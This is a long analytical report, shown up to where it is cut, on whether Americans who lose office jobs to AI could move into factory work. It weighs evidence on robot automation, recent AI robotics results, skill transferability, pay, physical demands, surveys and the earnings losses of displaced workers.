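China's factories need fewer workers than they once did, partly because machines do more of the work. An office worker who moves into an American factory could also lose the new job to a machine. Of these machines, economists have studied industrial robots the most. These are arms that repeat a programmed movement and, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The impact of technology on labor markets*, need no human operator.

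Factories use these robots mainly to weld and paint car bodies, stack boxes, and load metal parts into presses and cutting machines. The objects are rigid, and a clamp or tray holds each one in the same place every time, so a robot needs almost no vision to do the work.

People kept the jobs in which the object moves or changes shape. The cables that run through a car sag differently every time someone lifts them, and the person fitting them has to reach behind a panel and feel the connector click into place. Tesla tried to automate more of this kind of work for its Model 3. One machine was meant to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs, but it couldn't pick the mats up reliably and the company scrapped it. In 2018 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called the excessive automation a mistake.

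Product variety also protected factory jobs, because setting up a robot for a small order can cost more than doing the work by hand. Suppose an engineer needs 40 hours to program a robot and build a holder for a new bracket, and a worker needs three minutes to fit each bracket by hand. For an order of 500 brackets, the hand work takes 25 hours, which is less than the 40 hours of setup. For 200,000 brackets it takes 10,000 hours, and the robot saves nearly all of them. Small plants that often change products have therefore bought few robots. Newer AI could reduce this setup expense more than any other, because a robot that follows spoken instructions needs much less programming.

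Repairs are even harder to automate. When a line stops, a technician has to work out whether the cause is a worn gripper, a dirty sensor or a bad batch of parts, and then reach into the machine to fix it. Adding robots creates more repair work, but less than the work the robots replace, since otherwise few factories would buy them.

### What industrial robots did to jobs

The best-known estimate of the damage robots do to employment comes from the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo. They compared places. Comparing factories with and without robots would be misleading, because a factory that buys robots may be growing anyway. According to MIT Sloan, their data cover robot use in 19 industries and employment in 722 commuting zones, which are areas where most people both live and work.

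For each zone, they calculated how many robots it would have gained if each of its industries had adopted them at that industry's usual pace. A zone full of car plants therefore scores higher than one full of insurance offices. They took the pace from European industries so that a boom or slump in one American town couldn't drive the result. The zones with the highest scores had not been declining faster than others before 1990, and the effect was separate from that of imports from China and Mexico.

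Between 1990 and 2007 the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. In the average commuting zone, this lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. Each robot eliminated about six local jobs.

The national effect is smaller, because cheaper goods from one zone help buyers and employers in others. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* reports a national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot and a fall in wages of roughly 0.4%. That is somewhat more than 400,000 jobs in a period when American manufacturing lost almost 4 million, so robots were a cause of the decline but not the main one.

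Other economists doubt that the effect is even that large. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024) combined 644 estimates of the effect on employment from 33 studies. They found that journals and authors favour negative results, and that the effect was minimal after correcting for this. In *Robots and Wages*, Jurkat, Klump and Schneider also found an average effect on pay close to zero. A later version, with 2,468 estimates from 55 papers, found little bias overall but a preference for negative results in studies of the United States.

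These averages combine studies that measure different things, though. A firm that buys robots may hire more people because it takes orders from a rival, and a study of that firm alone includes the gain but misses the rival's job losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo's method includes both if the firms are in the same zone. The true American effect is probably smaller than their local figures, but Detroit could still have lost jobs even if the average across many countries is near zero.

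*Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2025) reviews 85 studies and finds that robots have so far raised productivity slightly at best. That helps explain why factories still employ so many people, because machines that save little money spread slowly.

Germany is the most relevant case for someone new to factory work. Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues followed German workers from 1994 to 2014 and found that robots reduced factory jobs, while new service jobs made up for the loss. People already in the factories mostly kept their jobs, often doing different tasks for the same employer. Young people lost out because plants with more robots hired fewer of them. AI has reduced office hiring in much the same way.

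### Where the machines stand in late 2026

Robots have recently become much better at work that earlier robots left to people. In November 2026 Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and ordinary instructions into movements of a robot's arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Humanoid robots from the American company Apptronik picked loose metal brackets out of bins and packed them into containers for the line, a job called kitting, with a 96% success rate.

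This was a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in DeepMind's wider tests, the new model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, a task the old model always failed, but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time.

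Robot hands remain a weak point. With five-fingered hands, DeepMind's July model screwed in a light bulb in only 36% of attempts, but with a simple two-fingered gripper it had an 89.6% success rate on precise insertion tasks, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. So the next factory jobs to be automated may be those that a gripper can do without a humanoid.

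General-purpose language models can now also control robots by writing code. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practiced each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

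Results varied widely by task. Astra never failed at the task closest to factory work, fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought in. It was also perfect on a toy piano and an abacus, and every model walked to its goal each time. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Soft, floppy objects were the problem, as with Tesla's mats, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

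Even that is changing quickly on real robots. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in the two months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, neither of which any AI had done before in this test. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

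### Why 96% is not enough, and why it may be

At a 96% success rate, a person has to step in for one item in 25. A hypothetical station that has to place one bracket a minute would handle 480 in an eight-hour shift and fail on about 19. If the line stops for the two minutes a person needs to sort out each failure, the plant loses about 38 minutes of production.

Errors also compound when a container needs several parts. If it needs ten brackets and each pick succeeds 96% of the time, only about 66% of containers come out complete. Getting 99% of them right requires each pick to succeed 99.9% of the time. DeepMind's 96% may refer to something larger than a single pick, in which case the robots are closer to the reliability an assembly line needs. An error that the robot detects also costs far less than a wrong bracket that ends up inside a car.

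But robots can reduce the number of people a factory needs even if they sometimes fail. If a factory ran ten of these stations side by side, with enough spare parts between them and the line that a short delay didn't stop it, the failures would take up about six and a half hours of someone's time per shift. Two people could handle that, where ten used to do the work by hand. DeepMind says automating kitting helps staff by giving technicians more time for complex build tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). That may well be true for skilled technicians, but a former clerk would more likely have applied for one of the kitting jobs being automated.

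### How many humanoids work in factories, and what they cost

Deployments are still small. One of the best documented ended in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where robots from the start-up Figure lifted sheet-metal parts into a holder so that conventional robots could weld them. Figure reported that over eleven months its robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running time, placing over 99% correctly per shift. An average American production worker works about 1,250 hours in seven months.

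The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, and many of those went to laboratories and showrooms. The International Federation of Robotics reported that factories installed 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, which is about forty times as many.

The price of robots is no longer the main obstacle. The Unitree G1, the humanoid that Artificial Analysis simulated, went on sale in 2024 from $16,000, though the cheapest version lacks dexterous hands. An American production worker earns about $66,000 a year at current pay and hours.

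Running the AI can cost more than the robot. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model finished one in ten of a set of very hard tasks on real robots, taking about 30 minutes and $115 in computing charges per completed task. Most of that cost came from failed attempts. If the model finished nine in ten, each success would take about 3 minutes and cost $12. A production worker on the average wage costs about $1.50 for three minutes, so the computing would still cost eight times as much as the worker. Dedicated robot models and falling computing prices could close that gap, and factories would automate easier tasks first.

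### AI in factories without robots

AI can reduce the need for some factory workers even if robots get no better at handling objects. Inspection is the clearest example, because a camera with image-recognition software can check every part for scratches, while a person would check only a sample. Planning production and ordering materials are desk jobs, and AI affects them as it does other desk jobs. About 3.9 million employees of American manufacturers are not production workers.

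In repair work, AI mostly gives advice. In Fox Business' *AI threatens blue-collar jobs, too*, the technology consultant Ed Watal predicted that software could capture the knowledge of experienced staff in a "digital supervisor twin". One twin might then support all the maintenance or quality engineers on a line, so plants would need fewer experienced people. This was one consultant's opinion from the early years of generative AI, but the mechanism is plausible. It could also help newcomers, as Davidson and Hadshar's AI coaching would.

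In *Artificial Intelligence in the Office and the Factory* (2025), Gustavo de Souza, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, used Brazil's official software register to study the effects of AI on workers. AI displaced young administrative workers but helped young production workers, apparently because it made machines easier for less skilled people to operate. This is some evidence that factory work could be a fallback for people who lose office jobs to AI. But wages are much lower in Brazil than in the United States, so Brazilian factories have less reason to replace workers altogether, and the study covers AI from before the recent improvement in robots.

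Over the longer term, automation could make it harder for beginners to become technicians. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models workplaces where novices learn by working next to experts and do routine tasks in return. When machines take over those tasks, output rises at once, but the best experts take on fewer novices, so their skills spread more slowly. This can happen even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. The effect reverses if the technology lets each expert supervise more people.

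Ide's model fits factories well, though it is not specific to them. Someone who loads a machine all day sees what the technician does when it jams. Without the loading job, that person would have to learn this from a college course or the software.

### How long assembly work might last

The official projection is that production occupations will shrink by only 0.4% by 2035, and Farley expects people to keep doing most of the work at Ford. If both are right, someone who retrains now can expect factory work to last for most of a career.

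Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, argued in September 2025 that humanoid robots' hands would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036, because companies train the robots largely on video, which contains no information about touch. The knot and T-shirt results make it harder to be confident in this view, though a 41% average is still far below what an assembly line would need. The bank Morgan Stanley expected in 2025 that humanoids would spread slowly until the mid-2030s and then much faster, with about a billion in use by 2050. If that is right, a 50-year-old could probably work in a factory until retirement, but a 25-year-old might not be able to.

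The fastest forecasts come from extrapolating this autumn's progress. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, found that the odds of the leading system beating a fixed 2024 model doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. If the recent pace lasts another year, the success rate on the hardest tasks would reach nine in ten by late 2027. At the earlier pace, it would be about a quarter by then. Three months of data is weak evidence of a trend, especially since much of the recent jump came from two models released within eight days of each other. The forecast also covers only test tasks, and a plant would still have to buy the robots, redesign its stations and convince its safety staff.

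Building enough robots also takes time. If humanoid shipments doubled every year from 2025, the world would have made about 3.3 million by the end of 2032. Those could cover America's 8.76 million production jobs only if each did the work of nearly three people and all of them went to American factories. But this limit is weaker than it seems, because millions of conventional robot arms already exist and better AI can let them do more tasks. AI could also speed up robot production, as Binder expects.

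Kitting, machine loading and simple packing could start to disappear from large plants within a few years, because robots can almost do them already. Wiring, trim and repairs should last longer, and so should work in small plants that change products often. Robots have improved so fast this autumn that no one can count on assembly work lasting beyond the early 2030s.

How much this matters depends on what the move costs. Suppose a former clerk gives up $20,000 in wages to take a six-month machining course, and then earns $4 an hour more than in the next best job. At current factory hours, that is about $8,700 a year, so the course pays for itself in a little over two years. Even under a fairly fast forecast, the clerk would have time to earn the money back. An assembly job that takes a few weeks to learn is less risky, unless the worker has to sell a house and move to another state. Four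 years of training as an electrician or maintenance technician is a longer commitment, but robots create such work as well as threaten it.

Factory job openings will probably fall well before factory employment does. If robots took over five jobs a year at a factory with 100 workers that usually hires 28 people a year, it could hire 23 instead and lay nobody off. If they took over 20 jobs a year, it could hire eight. Existing staff would notice little at first, as in Germany, but outside applicants would find far fewer openings.

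## Could displaced office workers do factory work, and would they take it?

Factories ask for few formal qualifications, so for former office workers considering the simplest jobs, pay, physical strain and location are usually bigger obstacles than training. The size of these obstacles depends on the worker's old job. A software developer who moved to an assembly line would typically lose about two thirds of their salary, while a receptionist might earn more.

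### How far apart two jobs are

Economists measure the distance between occupations by comparing the skills they use. The usual source is O*NET, the US government database on which Eloundou and colleagues built their exposure scores, which rates how important each skill and activity is in each occupation. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, turn these ratings into percentiles. A job that scores 90 for operating machines needs that skill more than the jobs of 90% of workers do. They then compare two jobs' lists of scores with a formula called cosine similarity:

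similarity = sum of (score in job A × score in job B) / (length of list A × length of list B)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. The result is 1 if two jobs need skills in the same proportions, and close to 0 if they share almost no skills.

This invented example uses three skills: processing information, dealing with the public and operating machines. An office clerk scores 90, 70 and 20, a customer service agent 70, 95 and 10, and an assembler 30, 10 and 90. The clerk's cosine similarity is 0.96 to the customer service agent but only 0.47 to the assembler.

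The formula gives the same result for a machinist moving to assembly as for an assembler moving to machining, so it can't show that the machinist could learn the new job much faster. It measures how much of a worker's experience the new job would use, not how long the job takes to learn.

Displaced workers tend to lose more earnings when their new jobs don't use their experience. Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston (2016), whose study Manning and Aguirre review, found that when workers' skills were 10 percentage points more transferable, their earnings losses after displacement were 1–4% smaller. Neffke and colleagues (2024) found that displaced workers who moved to jobs demanding more skill caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the workers who could get the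 more demanding jobs and those who couldn't.

Moving from a clerical job to a production line is usually a step down in required experience. In 2025, 36.6% of production workers needed earlier work experience to get their jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Production occupations*, compared with 55.6% of office workers, according to its *Office and administrative support occupations*. Many clerks would also stop using their most practised skill, dealing with people. About 40% of office support workers talk to people outside their organisation every few minutes, while 78% of production workers need only basic people skills.

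Some factory jobs resemble clerical work. Quality inspectors compare products with a specification, and material recording clerks keep track of parts and stock. Both jobs typically require only a high school diploma and pay a median of about $48,000 a year. But they consist largely of checking and recording, which cameras and software can increasingly do, so the factory jobs that clerks could learn most easily may also be among the first to be automated.

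### Credentials

Factory work's biggest advantage over other fallback jobs is that it requires few qualifications. In 2025, 48.5% of production workers were in jobs with no minimum education requirement, 48.1% were in jobs that required a high school diploma, and only about 3% were in jobs that required more. Nine in ten received training on the job. By contrast, McKinsey found that employers ask for a credential in about 85% of growing jobs. A former receptionist who can't afford a nursing course could still start on an assembly line.

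Skilled production work takes longer to get into, though it usually doesn't require a degree. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that machinists typically need a high school diploma and learn on the job, while some come through apprenticeships, vocational schools or community colleges. Tool and die makers, who make moulds and cutting tools for other machines, may also need college courses. A bachelor's degree would not help a former analyst much with either job.

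### Standing, noise and age

Moving from office work to factory work would be a large physical change. The table compares production workers with office and administrative support workers in 2025. Both groups cover all industries, so production workers include bakers as well as welders.

| | Production | Office and administrative support |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the workday spent standing | 83.3% | 17.8% |
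| Can choose whether to sit or stand | 10.7% | 76.9% |
| Must work in low postures, such as kneeling or stooping | 67.5% | 21.1% |
| Wear protection against noise | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| Can pause for a short unscheduled break | 40.5% | 66.5% |
| Have a work schedule that varies | 57.3% | 26.4% |
| May routinely work from home | under 0.5% | 21.5% |

Most healthy people could get used to standing all day, but someone with a bad back or knees often can't, and nine in ten production workers can't choose when to sit. Schedules could matter as much as the physical demands. A parent who picks up a child from school at three o'clock can often arrange that with an office manager, but an assembly line needs every station staffed until the shift ends.

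Age makes most of these barriers worse. Farber (2017) found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. Older displaced workers are also less likely to retrain, move house or change occupation.

But being young may not protect office workers from AI. The economist Dimitris Papanikolaou has studied how new technology affected individual workers' earnings between 1980 and 2010. In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (2025), he reports that technologies that replaced labour lowered earnings regardless of age. By contrast, technologies that made workers more productive mainly hurt older and better-paid staff, who often lacked the new skills, while newcomers to the occupation gained.

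### Where the jobs are

Office workers live almost everywhere, but factories are concentrated in fewer places. Manning and Aguirre looked at clerical and similar occupations in which workers are highly exposed to AI and poorly equipped to cope with losing their jobs. In 90% of 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, these occupations made up between 3.1% and 5.2% of employment. The highest shares were in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Carson City in Nevada, where universities and state governments employ many secretaries and clerks.

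Production jobs are much more geographically concentrated than office jobs. Data USA's *Other assemblers and fabricators* shows the highest concentration of assemblers in north-east Detroit, and its *Tool & die makers* shows that occupation clustered in a group of mostly rural Michigan counties. A university secretary in Laramie can't commute to either. Moving costs money and can force a partner to give up a job, and assembly work rarely pays enough to make up for that. A clerk who already lives near a plant, including one who works in its office, faces a much lower barrier.

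Younger workers cope better with a local collapse in jobs because they move elsewhere. Gathmann and colleagues (2020), also covered in Manning and Aguirre's review, found that employment barely fell among people under 50 in the four years after mass layoffs, while those aged 51 to 65 suffered a lasting loss of 3.4 percentage points. Moving would help less if AI cut office jobs in every city at once.

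### What the move would do to pay

Typical clerical pay is close to typical assembly pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a median of $47,450 a year for all office and administrative support workers in May 2025, and $46,990 for all production workers. The table compares six office occupations with assemblers, who earned a median of $45,450, and machinists, who earned $58,750. The developers' pay also comes from the bureau.

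| Old job | Median pay | Change on becoming an assembler | Change on becoming a machinist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | $38,010 | +20% | +55% |
| Customer service representative | $44,770 | +2% | +31% |
| General office clerk | $45,010 | +1% | +31% |
| Secretary or administrative assistant | $48,310 | −6% | +22% |
| Bookkeeping clerk | $50,670 | −10% | +16% |
| Software developer | $135,980 | −67% | −57% |

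How much an office worker's pay would change in a factory depends on the job they left. A general office clerk would earn about the same working as an assembler, and could earn nearly a third more after becoming a machinist. A developer who became an assembler would lose about $90,000 a year.

These medians overstate what an office worker would earn at first in a factory, because they include people with years of experience. If a new assembler earned 15% less than the assemblers' median, the wage would be about $38,600. A receptionist would then earn about as much as before, and a general clerk would earn 14% less. The machinist's wage would take longer to reach, since the trade takes years to learn.

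Overtime can raise factory workers' earnings above the bureau's annual medians, which exclude it. Overtime and the higher pay of skilled staff explain why the average production worker in manufacturing earns about $66,000 a year, while the typical assembler's basic pay is only about $45,000. Someone who needs regular hours to care for a relative couldn't count on overtime pay.

It may also make more sense to compare factory pay with a displaced clerk's other options, which are another clerical job, other work or no job at all, than with the old wage. The bureau projects that clerical work will still have more openings, with about 1.7 million a year in office support between 2025 and 2035, mostly to replace people who leave, against 867,700 in production occupations. But it assumes modest effects from AI. If employers stopped replacing the clerks who left, a factory job that paid 14% less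 could become the best offer available.

### The adaptive capacity index

Manning and Aguirre combine several of these barriers in an index of adaptive capacity, their term for how well workers could get through the loss of a job and into a new one. It covers 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of US workers, and has four equally weighted components:

- **Savings.** The median worker's net liquid wealth, meaning savings and investments minus unsecured debts, without counting homes, businesses or cars.
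- **Age.** The share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.
- **Local job market.** How densely jobs of all kinds cluster in the places where the occupation's workers live.
- **Skill transferability.** How similar the occupation's skills are to those of all other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.

The last component builds on the similarity measure:

transferability = sum of (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) / sum of (jobs × (1 + growth))

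The sums cover every occupation a worker might move to, and growth is that occupation's official projected growth from 2024 to 2034. An occupation that the bureau expects to shrink by 4% therefore keeps 96% of its weight. Much of a clerk's score can come from other clerical jobs, even though AI may be reducing all of them at the same time.

Manning and Aguirre calculate how far each occupation's score on each of the four components is above or below the average worker's, then average the four results and convert the average to a percentile. A score of 22% for general office clerks means the typical clerk is better placed to cope than 22% of American workers.

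Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt to job loss. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the lowest quarter for that capacity. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a companion article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate that 86% of these 6.1 million are women.

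Ten occupations make up the 6.1 million, and three of them account for about five million: general office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million) and medical secretaries (831,000). The total depends partly on the cut-off, which is 25%. Receptionists score 30%, so all 965,000 of them are excluded. Raising the cut-off to include occupations that score 30% would add about 1.3 million people, nearly all in similar jobs.

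Savings and location, more than skills, explain why exposed workers look adaptable. Across occupations, AI exposure correlates at 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with the density of the local job market, but only 0.23 with skill transferability. Savings mainly let people search for longer. In a study by Card and colleagues (2007), severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened the search without leading to noticeably better wages. Dense job markets mainly help people stay in their old occupation. A high adaptability score is therefore a sign that someone can hold out for something other than factory work. Clerks with few savings are more likely to need to take the first job they are offered.

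### Objections to the index

Commenting on an earlier draft, Papanikolaou mainly warned against treating exposure as displacement. Even in a growing occupation, people can lose their jobs if the new tasks need skills they don't have. In Papanikolaou's research with colleagues, people who lost their jobs and took large pay cuts at a new employer accounted for more than half of the average harm from new technology. The index starts from an occupation's average worker, so it can't distinguish a long-serving accountant who loses a job from a new graduate hired to do the accounts with AI.

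Papanikolaou also questions how Manning and Aguirre measure wealth. Their index leaves out housing, which makes sense if the aim is to measure money that people can spend at once, but a home is the main form of saving for many households. A 60-year-old secretary who has paid off a mortgage may be better off than the index implies, unless she needs the value of her house to pay for a move. Papanikolaou would prefer weights based on evidence about which characteristics protect displaced workers. Manning and Aguirre chose equal weights for simplicity. They tested many alternatives and found that clerical jobs stayed at the bottom, but they warn that the scores of individual occupations are more sensitive to such changes.

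Workers in the same occupation can differ widely, which an average doesn't show. Manning and colleagues give the example of two computer network architects who both score 99%. One is a 30-year-old in San Francisco who has worked in several industries, and the other is a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small firm in a smaller city. The average also leaves out other things that matter for factory work, including health, children, a partner's job and the distance to the nearest plant.

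The index is also most reliable when job losses are isolated, because its evidence comes from past layoffs at particular firms and in particular places, when related occupations were still hiring. Manning and colleagues say that if AI cut clerical, sales and customer service jobs at the same time, the number of jobs available might matter more than workers' individual characteristics.

### Would they want the work?

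In a 2024 YouGov survey for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, 80% of Americans thought that more manufacturing workers would be good for the country, but only 25% expected to be better off themselves in a factory than in their current work. The Heritage Foundation's *Actually, a Lot of People Do Want To Work in Factories* argues from the same poll that a quarter of people is a very large number, and that a lack of skills and the difficulty of moving hold them back.

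The American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, obtained the survey's raw data. Its *Is There Really Pent-Up Demand for Ten Times the Manufacturing Jobs* (2025) found that the 25% came from a group that left out retirees and nearly everyone already working in manufacturing. Among full-time workers, 22% agreed that they would be better off in a factory, while 10% already worked in manufacturing. Most of the 22% agreed only "somewhat", and about 6% agreed strongly.

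More than 100 million Americans work full time, so even 6% of them would be at least six million people, about ten times the number of factory openings in July 2026. Nationally, openings would run out long before willing workers did. But the question named no wage, shift or town, and many of those who agreed may have been cashiers or warehouse workers, for whom a factory job would be a step up. The 22% could easily be too high for office workers.

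If AI displaced a quarter of America's 17.8 million administrative support workers over five years, about 890,000 would lose their jobs each year. If 22% of them took factory jobs, that would be about 196,000 people a year, or roughly 5% of factory hires. If 6% did, it would be about 53,000. People without jobs may be less choosy than those with them, since 29% of unemployed people in the poll said they would be better off in a factory. But as AEI notes, many of them would presumably prefer almost any job to none.

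Young people seem to be the most willing to do factory work, although they are the least likely to think the country would gain from more manufacturing workers. In the Cato Institute's poll, 36% of people aged 18 to 29 thought they would be better off in a factory, more than in any other age group. In YouGov's *Industry Jobs* (2025), a December survey of 1,100 adults, 49% of people under 30 said the country would gain from more manufacturing workers, compared with 68% of people aged 65 and over. Among adults of all ages, 60% said this about manufacturing and 71% about health care.

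Many people also doubt that factory jobs would be safe from AI. In a February 2026 poll for the Alliance for American Manufacturing (*NEW POLL*, 2026), 69% of voters were concerned that AI threatens US manufacturing jobs. The alliance campaigns for American manufacturers and has a reason to publicise that worry, but a clerk who has lost a job to AI might well share it.

### Work is not only about pay

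A factory job would also have to replace what people valued in their old work besides money. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the study. Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, while a third mainly valued the work itself, 23% the social contact and 17% the status. One in five would keep working even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary.

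These motives were equally common among white-collar and blue-collar workers, which is evidence against the idea that office jobs provide meaning and factory jobs only a wage. But a particular person might not find the same satisfaction in both. Someone who likes having colleagues may find them on an assembly line, but a graphic designer who takes pride in good design would have no obvious outlet for it there. Most people in the survey were also satisfied with jobs they had at least partly chosen, whereas displaced office workers might take factory jobs only as a fallback.

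### What people have done so far

Interest in manual careers is growing. Prada (2026), in *Gen Z Is Choosing Trade School as AI Threatens White-Collar Jobs*, reports rising trade school enrolment among young Americans who want well-paid practical careers without large student debts. AFP's *Job Forever* (2026) links demand for trade schools to job insecurity. In an ADP survey, only 22% of people aged 27 to 39 who use AI several times a week believed their jobs were safe from elimination. But enrolment is a poor measure of whether displaced office workers would take factory jobs, because trade schools also train electricians, plumbers and car mechanics, and students who choose a trade over university at 18 haven't left office jobs.

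Employers are competing for some of these newcomers. *In the age of AI* (Alter, 2026) quotes an October article in The Atlantic about companies offering incentives to future machine operators, carpenters and bricklayers. Alter is sceptical about bricklaying because of its injuries. In one study, masonry workers had 105 overexertion injuries that caused time off work per 10,000 full-time workers, compared with 69 in construction as a whole.

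In a late-2025 survey of more than 3,000 white-collar professionals in North America by the job site FlexJobs, over 60% said they would consider a skilled trade for greater stability. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026), which cites the figure from the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail, notes that considering a change is very different from making one.

The same article summarises 2026 press reports from the Guardian and The Globe and Mail about nine people in North America and Europe who had left office or design careers, or planned to. None of them chose production work. A software engineer joined the police, a public relations worker went back to university, and a former advertising producer took up acting and works as a barista. Others became a baker, a personal trainer and the co-founder of a window repair company. One retrained as an electrical engineer,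 one was training in electrical installation, and one planned to become a handyman.

The nine people journalists picked for their stories mostly chose work with some independence, a recognised skill or direct contact with customers, which assembly-line jobs rarely offer. So small and selected a group can't show how common any choice is, and the Guardian did not present its interviews as evidence of an exodus. Most of the nine also left before anyone dismissed them, so they had time to choose. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) similarly describes people leaving offices for teaching, health care and the trades, and warns that the new careers can involve trade-offs.

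### Who could plausibly move

General clerks, receptionists and customer service workers who live near a plant and are fit enough to stand all day are the most plausible recruits. Their pay would change little or even rise, and they would need no new credential. Many have few savings, so they may also have to take work quickly. But most people in the index's most vulnerable group are women, and women held only 36% of jobs among "other assemblers and fabricators" in 2024 and 3% among tool and die makers. Factories would have to recruit from a group they have mostly failed to attract, particularly for the better-paid skilled jobs.

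Secretaries and bookkeeping clerks would lose somewhat more by starting on a production line. The move makes the most financial sense for them if it leads to a skilled job such as machining. People in their thirties have far more time to reach such a job than people in their late fifties.

Graduates who never got the office job they trained for are easier to recruit into factories than their degrees suggest. They are more mobile than older workers, and their age group is the most open to factory work. But they have the longest careers ahead of them, so they have the most to lose if robots take over assembly work in the 2030s.

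Experienced developers, analysts and managers could learn assembly work, but few would take it while they had savings and other options. Manufacturers would be more likely to hire them for other desk jobs, in planning, purchasing, software or engineering.

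## Where did workers go after earlier waves of job loss?

The past behavior of displaced workers is better evidence than people's answers to polls about what they would do. Most Americans who lost their jobs in earlier waves found other work, often at lower pay. One detailed study of individual careers found that few people moved into factories from other industries. Factories have taken in large numbers of newcomers mainly when they were growing fast and paying more than the work those people left.

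### What losing a job costs

Comparing a displaced worker's old and new pay understates the earnings lost, because pay would usually have risen in the old job. Suppose a bookkeeper earning $50,000 loses the job and earns $45,000 six years later, while similar bookkeepers who kept their jobs now earn $55,000. The bookkeeper's pay has fallen 10%, but the earnings loss after displacement is $10,000, or 18% of what the old job would now pay.

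*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) set the standard for measuring how job loss affects workers' earnings. Using quarterly earnings records from 1974 to 1986 for a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's workers, it compared 9,568 people who left their firms between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. All of them had joined their firms by 1974. The records didn't give the reasons for leaving, so the study concentrated on firms whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30% from its late-1970s peak, where most departures were probably involuntary.

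Six years after leaving one of these firms, workers were still losing about $1,500 a quarter in 1987 dollars, or 25% of their old earnings. Their pay began to fall behind about three years before they left, and the gap hardly narrowed after the third year following their departure. In the version published in 1993, Jacobson and colleagues report that the losses depended only slightly on age and sex.

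Displaced workers who changed sector lost more of their expected earnings than those who didn't. Factory workers who found another factory job lost 18% to 20%, whether or not they stayed in the same branch of manufacturing, while those who left manufacturing lost 38%. People displaced from other sectors lost 18% if they stayed in their old industry and 34% if they moved into manufacturing. The 34% is imprecise because few people made that move. Those who did may also have had the worst alternatives. But even in the 1980s, when factory jobs still paid comparatively well, a factory job didn't restore the earnings of the typical worker who came from another sector.

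Pennsylvania was a hard place to lose a job in the early 1980s, especially around Pittsburgh. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that in a labour market as strong as Philadelphia's, the average loss would have been about 70% as large. Couch and Placzek's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (2010) found smaller losses in Connecticut, of more than 30% at first and up to 15% six years later. In both states the losses fell mostly on people who claimed unemployment insurance, and Pennsylvania had unusually many of them. Workers in Washington state who lost their jobs in the recession of 2007–2009 had earnings losses of 16% after five years. A long-term loss of about 15% is therefore a safer estimate for an ordinary state than 25%.

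Workers also lose more when they are laid off in a weak economy. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter calculated in 2011 that American men laid off from long-held jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. If companies save their AI layoffs for the next recession, as Goldman Sachs expects based on past experience, the layoffs will come when workers lose the most earnings.

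### Why the losses last

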